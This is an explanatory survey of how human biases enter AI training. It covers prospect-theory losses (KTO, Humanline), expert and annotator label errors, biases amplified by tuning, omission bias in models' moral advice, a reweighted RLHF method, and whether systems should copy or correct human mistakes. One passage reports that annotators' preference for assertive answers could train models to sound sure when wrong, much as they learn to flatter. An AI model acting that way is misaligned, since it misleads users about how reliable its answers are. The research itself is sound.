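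A theorem in *PIPA* (2025) shows that KTO with equal weights maximises the average probability that a certain kind of classifier gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy maximises the average logarithm of that probability. A few wrong labels therefore do less damage under KTO. If the classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1 percent, the cross-entropy loss is 6.9 and keeps growing as that probability falls, while KTO's loss is 0.999 and can never exceed 1.

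When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with its logarithm, which turns the loss into cross-entropy with a reference point, the model scored 11.0 points lower on maths and 9.4 lower on mixed reasoning. A psychologist could describe the change as removing the declining sensitivity that people show to larger losses, while a statistician could describe it as removing the cap on how much a wrong label can add to the training loss. The experiment doesn't show which description is right.

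The cap may also matter less on other data. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with cross-entropy averaged 36.4 percent over six benchmarks, about the same as with SimPO (36.4) and CPO (35.9), two methods that learn from pairs.

### Humanline and the weighting function

KTO leaves out the weighting function because people never see a language model's full set of probabilities. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) brings it back to explain why online training usually works better than offline training. In offline training, a model learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. In online training, it keeps writing new answers for a reward model or an answer checker to score, which is slower and less stable.

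Liu and colleagues argue that people judge a model by what they think it is likely to produce, and that people overestimate how likely extreme outcomes are. The ideal training data would therefore contain answers in the proportions people perceive. Liu and colleagues prove that the closer the data come to these proportions, the tighter the limit on the error in estimating how much people value the model's answers. They then argue that a model's own recent answers come closer to these proportions than another model's answers. This step relies on an illustration that assumes people distort the probabilities of text the same way they distort the probabilities of winning money.

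Their second argument concerns clipping in PPO and GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Both algorithms compute the ratio of each token's probability after an update to its probability before, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the ratio leaves a fixed range, such as 0.85 to 1.15, the clipped part of the loss stops changing with it. PPO's designers introduced clipping to keep training stable, but Liu and colleagues derive it from the weighting function.

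1. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability p, and for tiny probabilities Ω(p) is approximately p^γ. This is the product of the answer's token probabilities, each raised to the power γ, so a program can imitate human perception one token at a time.
2. To do so, the program rejects a token if its ratio is below M × B. M is an upper limit on the ratio, and B is a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta(γ, 1) distribution.
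3. Liu and colleagues add a similar test for the inverse ratio and allow any Beta distribution in either test.
4. They let both parameters of each Beta distribution grow without limit while its mean stays fixed. B then stops varying, and the program keeps only the tokens whose ratios lie within a fixed range, as in clipping.

The last step departs from human perception. For people, γ lies between 0 and 1 and the other Beta parameter is 1. At γ = 0.65, B has an average of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the cutoff varies widely from token to token, whereas clipping has a constant cutoff. The theorem shows that clipping and human-like distortion belong to the same broad family. This is a much weaker result than showing that clipping distorts probabilities as people do. PPO and GRPO also have an unclipped term, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ratios outside the range can still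 affect training through it.

### What Humanline achieved

The practical method makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every k steps, the program updates the reference model with the weights the trained model had just before its latest update. It also limits each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss. Neither change uses γ, and the researchers chose the range because it worked best.

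They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions, using labels from a reward model. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers, after adjusting for length.

| Method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
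| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

Humanline closed the gap with online training, and for GRPO it did so in less than a sixth of the time. But without the adjustment for length, offline KTO with Humanline won 14.7 percent of comparisons, compared with 14.1 percent for ordinary offline KTO and 19.5 percent for online KTO.

Updating the reference copy produced most of the improvement, and without it the model did as badly as with ordinary offline training. Clipping was needed to close the rest of the gap.

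The method also needs good data. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 67.5 percent with Humanline when it learned from a smaller Gemma model's answers, slightly more than the 66.5 percent it reached with online training. With answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached only 56.3 percent. Liu and colleagues found that they could judge the quality of the data before training by how probable the answers' tokens were under the reference copy. Training on the least probable quarter of the answers gave significantly worse results than training on the rest.

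For mathematics, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and rewarded it mainly for correct answers. Its performance fell when it generated new solutions only every 64 steps, in batches 64 times as large. With Humanline, it solved 59.3 percent of the test problems, the same as the fully online version. Training collapsed when the researchers updated the reference copy at every step, so they updated it every 12 to 24 steps.

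### Do the gains show that the model of people is right?

In the experiments behind prospect theory, people answered questions about sums of money they could see. In KTO and Humanline, the "gain" is the logarithm of how much more likely training has made an answer. Someone who gives a thumbs-up reads the answer but cannot see this number. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the one for text. Liu and colleagues say they assume that probability distortion has the same shape in both settings, because measuring it over so many possible outputs is intractable.

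The mathematics results make the psychological explanation harder to accept, because whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on how people perceive it. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in human language. Researchers have also applied KTO to similar tasks, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models on the results of running code.

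Outdated training data offer a simpler explanation. If a model learns from answers that an earlier version wrote, its probabilities for those answers may be very different from the earlier version's, and a few extreme ratios between the two can disrupt an update. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh links Humanline to GLM-5, a Chinese coding model whose developers train it on slightly outdated answers. The developers' report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes ignoring any token whose ratio falls outside a set range, a step much like Humanline's, but justifies it as a way to prevent instability. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) reports that old data alone can push many tokens outside the clipping range and slow training, so it corrects for the age of the data separately. The Chicago Booth article calls prospect theory "but one possible explanation".

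A better test would vary the psychological parameters and check whether the values measured in people work best. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) does part of this for a different problem, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision from a classifier. It switches off loss aversion, probability weighting and the reference point one at a time, and tries several strengths of each. For language models, the nearest equivalent is KTO's test of different weights, where the setting closest to human loss aversion did badly on two of the four benchmarks. Humanline's comparison of its two versions also suggests that matching people more closely doesn't help, since fixed clipping worked at least as well as the random rejection that can imitate human weighting.

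## What happens when models learn from mistaken human judgements?

KTO and Humanline deliberately build a human distortion into training. Human errors also get into models unintentionally, through labels from experts and annotators.

### Which expert errors does a model copy?

A model trained on expert labels will copy the experts' errors when those errors depend on the model's inputs. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical robot umpire in baseball. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but human umpires call a shorter, wider and roughly oval zone, and a robot trained on their calls would learn that zone instead.

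The robot could even be worse than the umpires. Suppose, for example, that umpires wrongly call a ball on 70 percent of the pitches that cross one corner of the strike zone. A robot that always gives the umpires' most likely call would get all of those pitches wrong. It would still get the best possible score when tested against new calls by umpires.

Errors that depend on something missing from the model's input do less harm. For example, a radiologist who has just read several negative X-rays in a row may feel that a positive one is due, and vice versa. A model that processes one X-ray at a time can't learn this pattern. The error makes some labels wrongly positive and others wrongly negative, so it acts mostly as noise.

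Fatigue can cause both noise and bias. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 percent more common at the end of a shift than at the start. If a fresh radiologist misread 4 percent of X-rays, a tired one would misread up to 5 percent. If the extra errors are mostly missed fractures, too many X-rays will be labelled "normal", and a model trained on these labels will underestimate the chance of a fracture.

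A developer who knew how long each radiologist had been working could include the hours as an input during training, then use the model to predict what a rested radiologist would say. But Kleinberg and colleagues know of no algorithm that accounts for fatigue when automating medical judgements, and developers typically don't record the hours.

This correction also assumes that a rested radiologist would get the answer right. In one experiment, researchers added a picture of a gorilla to the last X-ray in a set, and many radiologists didn't notice it. If experts overlook something even when rested, a model can't learn to find it from their labels.

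### Predicting pain instead of diagnoses

Developers can sometimes avoid experts' errors by using a different label. X-rays of arthritic knees are usually labelled with a clinician's grade of severity. Pierson and colleagues (2021) instead trained a neural network to predict from the X-rays how much pain patients reported.

In the study that *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes, the patients were 45 to 79 years old and had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and evaluated it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295. They also had it predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

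They then compared the average pain of different racial and income groups among patients with equally severe arthritis. Any remaining gap is one that the severity measure does not explain. According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network predicted patients' pain 61 percent better than traditional measures did and accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap. If clinicians' grades explained 1 point of a 10-point gap, for example, the network would explain about 5.

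The network based its predictions on the X-rays, so the images must contain information about pain that the usual grades leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. A network trained on the clinicians' grades would have learned to miss these problems too. Because it was trained on pain instead, the network could use the same X-ray to identify a patient as ill even if their pain had previously seemed to have no visible cause.

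*Assessing Pain Research* calls this result uncommon, because machine learning on medical data more often risks preserving existing disparities. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* considers the study novel because the researchers built the algorithm specifically to remedy a disparity.

Patients' reports are also human judgements and can contain errors. They are a good label for finding people in pain, but they would be no use for detecting a tumour that the patient can't feel.

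### Annotators who trust confident answers

There is evidence that confidence hides errors from annotators, though the earlier example of a confident wrong answer beating a correct one was invented. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Other crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error.

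The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects, possibly because they take more work to find. The crowdworkers also agreed with each other less about factual errors than about any other kind.

Asking about each error separately didn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that belonged to a different request. Crowdworkers found more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though whether an answer is true doesn't depend on which request it appears under. They seem to have formed a bad impression and let it affect their other judgements.

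In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models sound more assertive or more cautious. They checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the answer was assertive. Excluding refusals, the researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

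Overall, answers that sounded more assertive got higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68). This may be partly because good answers tend to sound assertive. But if annotators also reward assertiveness for its own sake, a model trained on their ratings could learn to sound sure when it is wrong, much as it can learn to flatter.

The evidence that this happens in training is preliminary. Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues didn't compare versions of the same model with and without RLHF, so other differences between the models could explain the result.

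### Do biases come from tuning?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text. They then tune it, often on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning) and sometimes also with RLHF. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models for human-like biases before and after tuning.

One test measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Offered a 20 percent chance of $4,000 or a 25 percent chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the $4,000. When both chances are four times as high, at 80 and 100 percent, they tend to choose the $3,000. The bias score is the increase in the share of $3,000 answers from the first choice to the second, so 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch.

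Another test measured belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, someone might accept this invalid argument: all diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The score for this test is how much more often a model judges an argument correctly when real-world knowledge points to the right answer than when the argument uses made-up words.

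| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, with RLHF added | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

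Scores went up in every column after tuning. Results were more mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding an obviously inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive.

Low scores don't necessarily mean that the pretrained models reasoned well. In the decoy test, pretrained GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the products were. A model that ignores a question's content can't show a bias that depends on that content. Pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated examples of the question format. This is about the same as the tuned model's score, so tuning may have revealed a bias that was already there.

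A later experiment supports this interpretation. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained models and two instruction datasets, trained all four combinations three times each, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared an instruction dataset, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the biases came from the instruction data.

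Grouping the models by pretrained model scored 0.104 on a measure of how cleanly the groups separate, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random grouping. Even the best-separated groups overlapped a great deal, but the same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had tuned. Cleaning up the tuning data may therefore not be enough, since people also wrote much of the text used in pretraining. The experiment swapped only instruction datasets, so it provides little evidence about biases that come from annotators' comparisons.

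### Moral advice that favours doing nothing

Tuned models can also have stronger biases than people do. People often prefer doing nothing to acting, a tendency called omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

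In a second study with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas without changing their logic. The models tended to answer "no" to either wording, so their advice could flip with the phrasing. People's answers stayed fairly stable. The models showed both biases again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the biases. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Training for good chatbot behaviour therefore apparently produced these biases, while training on what people do in experiments did not. Maier told Dolan that collecting people's ratings of answers is "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases".

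This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that biases come mainly from pretraining. The cross-tuning experiment compared how closely models resemble each other across many biases, whereas Cheung and colleagues tested whether two particular biases grew after tuning. Pretraining could determine most of a model's biases while chatbot tuning strengthens some of them. But the evidence that tuning is the source comes from a single family of models, and it doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings from the rest of the chatbot training.

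Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested 13 models, including several newer ones, on two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and a friend could end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for permission, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to intervene. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so Lee and colleagues count that pair of answers as omission bias.

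The rate ranged from 6.0 percent for GPT-4o to 55.0 percent for Gemma 3 12B. It was 11.9 percent for Grok 4.3, 17.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 percent for GLM-4.6. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 49.1 percent with 8 billion parameters to 11.0 percent with 70 billion.

These rates would be lower on ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers from different schools disagreed. The five supplementary models, which included Claude and Grok, averaged 16.6 percent on these dilemmas but 7.5 percent on a random sample from the full set. The researchers didn't test people, so the study can't show whether the newer models are more biased than humans.

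Doing nothing also always meant answering "no", so a model that favours the word "no" would seem to have omission bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes/no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

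Lee and colleagues tried several prompts that might reduce the bias in eight of the models. The table shows the average results.

| Prompt | "No" to both (omission bias) | "Yes" to both (action bias) | Consistent decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer immediately | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reason step by step first | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
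| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved omission bias, but about half of that reduction came from models switching to "yes" both times, which is just as inconsistent. The two prompts that asked for an answer before any reasoning made omission bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has chosen inaction, it may use its later reasoning to justify that choice.

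### Trusting suspicious labels less

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to stop annotators' biases from reaching the model. In RLHF, a number called β sets how reliably people are assumed to pick the better answer. Standard RLHF uses the same β for every comparison. They give each comparison its own β, with a low value if the annotator's choice looks biased.

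1. Another language model, the judge, sees the prompt and both answers. It estimates D, the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. The program calculates β = logistic(k(θ − D)), using the same logistic curve as KTO. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β changes around it.
3. The reward model learns from the usual loss, with the β for that comparison.
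4. A language model then trains on the resulting rewards with GRPO.

In their main experiment, Horter and colleagues set k to 30 and θ to 0.40, which makes β fall steeply.

| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Suppose three annotators fall for a bias and choose answer B, and one chooses the correct answer, A. Let g be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The total loss is

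−log logistic(β_sound g) − 3 log logistic(−β_biased g).

At g = 0, the slope of this loss is (3β_biased − β_sound)/2. The curve has a single lowest point, which lies at a positive g only if the slope at zero is negative. The reward model will therefore prefer the correct answer only if

β_sound > 3β_biased.

A fixed β cannot satisfy this condition, which is why the wrong answer scored higher in the earlier medical example. But if the judge gives the sound choice a D of 0.3 and the biased ones a D of 0.5, the sound choice's β is about 20 times as high as theirs, and the best-fitting gap is about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer.

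The judge has to do more than rank the choices correctly. With D values of 0.38 and 0.42, the sound label's β is only 1.8 times as high, so the wrong answer still wins. It also wins with values of 0.1 and 0.2, which are both so far below the threshold that all four labels count almost in full.

With a low β, the model treats a biased label as nearly random rather than reversing it, so the label still counts slightly in favour of the wrong answer. If every annotator made the same mistake, there would be no correct label to trust more.

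The same condition explains why the judge must assess the choice rather than the question. If β depends only on whether a question is likely to trigger a bias, all four labels get the same β and the model learns the majority answer. Horter and colleagues tested this on BRU, a set of 205 questions. A model trained with scores for the question alone answered correctly 9.4 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent for a fixed β. With scores for the chosen answer, it was correct 54.6 percent of the time.

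### How well did it work?

The main experiment used CogBias, a dataset of 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each case to two options, one sound and one biased. They simulated annotators rather than having people label the cases, including three comparisons that favoured the biased option for every one that favoured the sound option.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model chose the sound option 42.4 percent of the time before tuning. After training with a fixed β of 1, the rate fell to about 1.8 percent, and other fixed or random values were no better. With the judge's β, the rate was 67.6 percent.

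The fixed-β result shows how training can amplify a bias, as with the robot umpire's corner. A quarter of the labels were sound, but fewer than one in fifty of the language model's answers were. The reward model learned to score the biased option somewhat higher, and the language model then learned to choose the higher-scoring option almost every time.

Horter and colleagues also varied the proportion of biased labels.

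| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers, β fixed at 1 | Sound answers, β from the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varies at random | 49.3% | 83.7% |

With equal numbers of biased and sound labels, the labels cancel out under a fixed β and the model does about as well as guessing. With five biased labels for each sound one, the sound label's β must be more than five times as high as a biased label's to outweigh them.

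The average is 67.6 percent, but results differed greatly between biases. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85 percent accuracy, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55 percent, the share rose by at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues stress that poor judging did no further harm, but with a fixed β the model was already wrong about 98 percent of the time, which left little room for it to get worse.

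They also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83 to 57 percent. On average, the changes to β still helped where the judge was right more than they hurt where it was wrong. But the researchers recalculated β without training new models, so they can't say how many answers would have stayed correct.

The method needs some reliable labels to start with. The judge consistently picked the wrong option for some biases, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify those biases and reverse the judge's scores on them. They also chose k and θ using examples with known answers.

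The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training directly on the judge's verdicts, which could have been a strong baseline. After calibration, the judge identified the biased option in 82.2 percent of validation pairs, more often than the trained model avoided it on the test questions. On BRU, where GPT-5.2 Thinking was the judge, the judge was right 98.0 percent of the time and the trained model only 49.2 percent. When most labels are wrong in a known way, ignoring them may work better than giving them less weight. Real annotators have tastes and knowledge that a judge lacks, which is a reason to keep their labels, but the simulated annotators had neither.

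Some evidence suggests that the method works more widely. Tuning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, another small model, from 45.8 to 60.0 percent. A Mistral model trained on BRU also became slightly better at resisting anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to an initial number or idea. Its score on 100 CogBias questions rose from 37.7 to 44.3 percent. Training on CogBias barely changed Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

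In all of these cases, the researchers had an answer they could treat as correct, but most requests to a chat assistant have no such answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model reinterpret what people chose risks paternalism. The trained models only had to answer A or B, so the experiments don't show whether the method would reduce bias in longer answers.

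## Should a system copy human errors or correct them?

Whether a system should copy human errors depends on whether it is predicting people, advising them or acting for them. A forecast of what people will do has to include their mistakes, but an adviser that repeats those mistakes is of little use.

Suppose a client is about to receive a $1,000 bonus. They can take it in cash or leave it in a savings plan for a year, in which case their employer adds $400. The client discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.5 per year, and chooses by softmax with β = 0.01 per dollar. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

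| When the client decides | Cash feels like | Plan feels like | Chance of choosing cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A year before payday | $667 | $700 | 42% |
| On payday | $1,000 | $933 | 66% |
| On payday, if perfectly patient | $1,000 | $1,400 | 2% |

A bank with 1,000 such clients should expect about 660 of them to withdraw the money on payday. If it assumed they were patient, it would expect about 18 withdrawals and run short of cash. The bank can make this forecast without deciding whether the clients are making a mistake, but an adviser who speaks to a client before payday does have to decide, as does anyone designing an automated account manager that moves the money.

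### Tuned models are worse at predicting long games

Researchers increasingly use language models to predict how people behave, usually models that developers have tuned to give answers people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests whether this tuning makes the predictions worse. It compares pretrained models with tuned versions from the same developers, using 120 pairs of openly available models and 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games.

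In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether a product is good, 20 times in a row. The researchers showed each model the rules and the history up to a decision, then recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They compared models in pairs and judged the better one to be the model whose probabilities correlated more closely with what people did. They excluded pairs if either model put too little probability on the permitted answers or if both predicted poorly.

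| Task | Pretrained model better | Tuned model better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Two-option games, repeated 10 times | 81 | 13 |
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Two-option games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Differences in wording don't explain the pretrained models' lead in the longer games, because they still won about five to one when both models in a pair received identical text. When the researchers told the models to predict what a human would do, the pretrained models won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation.

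The history of play seems to matter more. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, the tuned models won 61 to 32. From the second round on, they lost 82 to 4. The same switch occurred in the other two games with round-by-round results, although the tuned models led only narrowly in the first round (39 to 33 and 30 to 23).

Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning teaches a model what people endorse, whereas players in long games bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. They point to a formula for the model that RLHF would ideally produce:

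new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/τ),

where r is the reward model's score and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a pretrained model gives a 30 percent chance that a player will retaliate and a 70 percent chance that they will cooperate. If cooperation scores 2 points higher and τ is 1, the chance of retaliation falls to about 5 percent after tuning. The researchers didn't measure these scores for their games, so this is a plausible explanation that they have yet to test directly.

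It also can't be the full explanation, because "normative" can mean either what game theory prescribes or what people approve of. In the one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. But in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players betray each other at equilibrium, and annotators presumably don't reward betrayal. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning may also reinforce textbook answers, since these games appear often in training text.

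The count of 213 to 22 overstates the independent evidence, because 97 of the 235 comparisons come from one model family, Qwen. But the differences were often large. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the pretrained model's correlation with people's decisions was typically higher by 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, though only by 0.11 in the repeated two-option games. The human players all faced language models rather than other people, and the study couldn't include commercial models whose pretrained versions are not public.

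Shapira and colleagues also cite *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), in which Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues found that language models predict more rational behaviour than people show. This is compatible with the tuned models' success on lotteries, because a model can overestimate people's rationality and still predict their choices better than its pretrained version does. But such a model would forecast too few withdrawals for the bank.

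These results concern models' predictions of other people, while the earlier finding that tuning gave models a stronger certainty effect and belief bias came from tests of the models' own answers. The two findings are compatible because a model could pick up a human bias in its own choices and still fail to expect a human to hold a grudge.

### A model trained to copy people

Developers can also train a model specifically to predict human choices. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, covering about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices. Only the words recording people's responses counted towards the training loss, so the model learned to predict what people chose, whether or not they chose well.

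The table shows the probability each model typically gave to the choice a person made, converted from the average losses in the paper.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised psychological models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
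| Logical reasoning questions | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the specialised models, including one based on prospect theory, in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. Its result on logical reasoning is less impressive. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment did too, spreading the probability evenly would have given 20 percent, slightly more than Centaur did.

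Centaur also reproduced differences between people when it played by itself. In one task, a player picks a spaceship that usually flies to one planet but occasionally to another. The player may find treasure there. If a ship makes a rare detour and the player finds treasure, a player who plans ahead will switch to the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. A player who repeats choices that led to treasure will stick with the same ship. People range from one strategy to the other, and many mix the two. Centaur's simulated players showed the same range.

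Critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could in principle be fitted to data from any source. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning the first move in the spaceship task, but accepts that it reproduces the structure of people's suboptimal behaviour.

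These objections matter little to the bank as long as the forecasts are accurate, but they matter to an adviser, who needs to know which of a client's choices are mistakes. Centaur might correctly predict that a client will take the cash without showing whether the client is impatient or has rent to pay. The impossibility result for inferring preferences implies that even a perfect forecast of behaviour wouldn't tell the adviser which choices were mistakes.

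### The case for correcting errors

An adviser trained to recommend whatever similar clients chose would recommend cash to everyone on payday, because 66 percent of clients take it then. As with the robot umpire, a common mistake would become the recommendation even for people who would not have made it.

The main argument for correcting people is that they don't endorse many of their own errors. A year before payday, our client planned to save. Most smokers want to quit, and a radiologist who misses a fracture at the end of a long shift doesn't defend the diagnosis as a preference. A system that copies such errors serves neither the person's goals nor anyone else's.

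An adviser can correct people gently by giving them information. It could remind the client of the plan they made last year and point out that waiting earns $400, and the client could still take the cash. Even people who dislike paternalism, which means overriding or steering someone's choices for their own good, usually accept this.

Defenders of correction can also reply that a system can't avoid steering people. A company's choice of default for its retirement plan has a large effect on how many employees join, as Beshears and colleagues found. The company could instead make every employee tick "yes" or "no", but asking on payday would favour cash and asking a year earlier would favour saving, so choosing when to ask also means choosing which of the employees' preferences to follow.

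### When an apparent mistake isn't one

The client may have good reasons for taking the cash. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that we should judge a mental shortcut by how well it works in the environment where people use it, an idea called ecological rationality. "Take the money while it's there" is a poor rule if the savings plan is certain to pay. But if the employer has a 30 percent chance of going bust, leaving the plan to pay nothing, waiting is worth 0.7 × $1,400 = $980 on average, so the cash is the better choice.

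A client who has worked for several unreliable employers might follow this rule without being able to explain it. An adviser that assumed the plan was safe would attribute the client's choice to impatience and try to correct a habit that had served the client well. The habit could still be wrong for this employer, since a shortcut that works in one environment can fail in another. The adviser may also know more about the plan's finances than the client does.

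Other disagreements are about what it means to choose well. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute the common assumption that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as much as possible. Suppose the client had promised the bonus to a brother and took the cash to keep that promise. This might cost them $400 and leave them worse off by their own account of what they enjoy. An adviser that scored every option by its payoff would treat the choice as a calculation error, even though the client was keeping a promise.

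The adviser's best response is to show what its recommendation depends on and how uncertain it is. It could explain that waiting is better if the plan has more than about a 71 percent chance of paying, and that it estimates the chance at 95 percent. A client who has heard rumours of bankruptcy can then see where they and the adviser disagree. A bare instruction to save would hide the assumption that most needs checking. However, an impatient client can also use the uncertainty as an excuse not to save.

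### Instructions and intentions

The choice is harder for an account manager that acts for the client than for an adviser, because the client may not get a chance to ignore its decision. A similar problem arises when someone gives a robot a mistaken order. Horter, Markham, Trigoni and Booth address it in *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?*, which the publication index rankdblp lists among the papers at the 2026 Human-Robot Interaction conference in Edinburgh.

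Horter, in *DPhil the Future*, argues that robots should follow people's intentions. If someone tells a robot carrying heavy groceries to "just toss it wherever", a robot that obeyed literally would throw the bag at the wall. Horter describes a project in which a robot that detects a possible error uses a language model to suggest what the person probably meant, and can check before acting. If someone asks for a tomato and there are none in the house, the robot could offer a similar ingredient. If they ask it to put dishes in the dishwasher and some aren't dishwasher-safe, it could ask whether they are sure.

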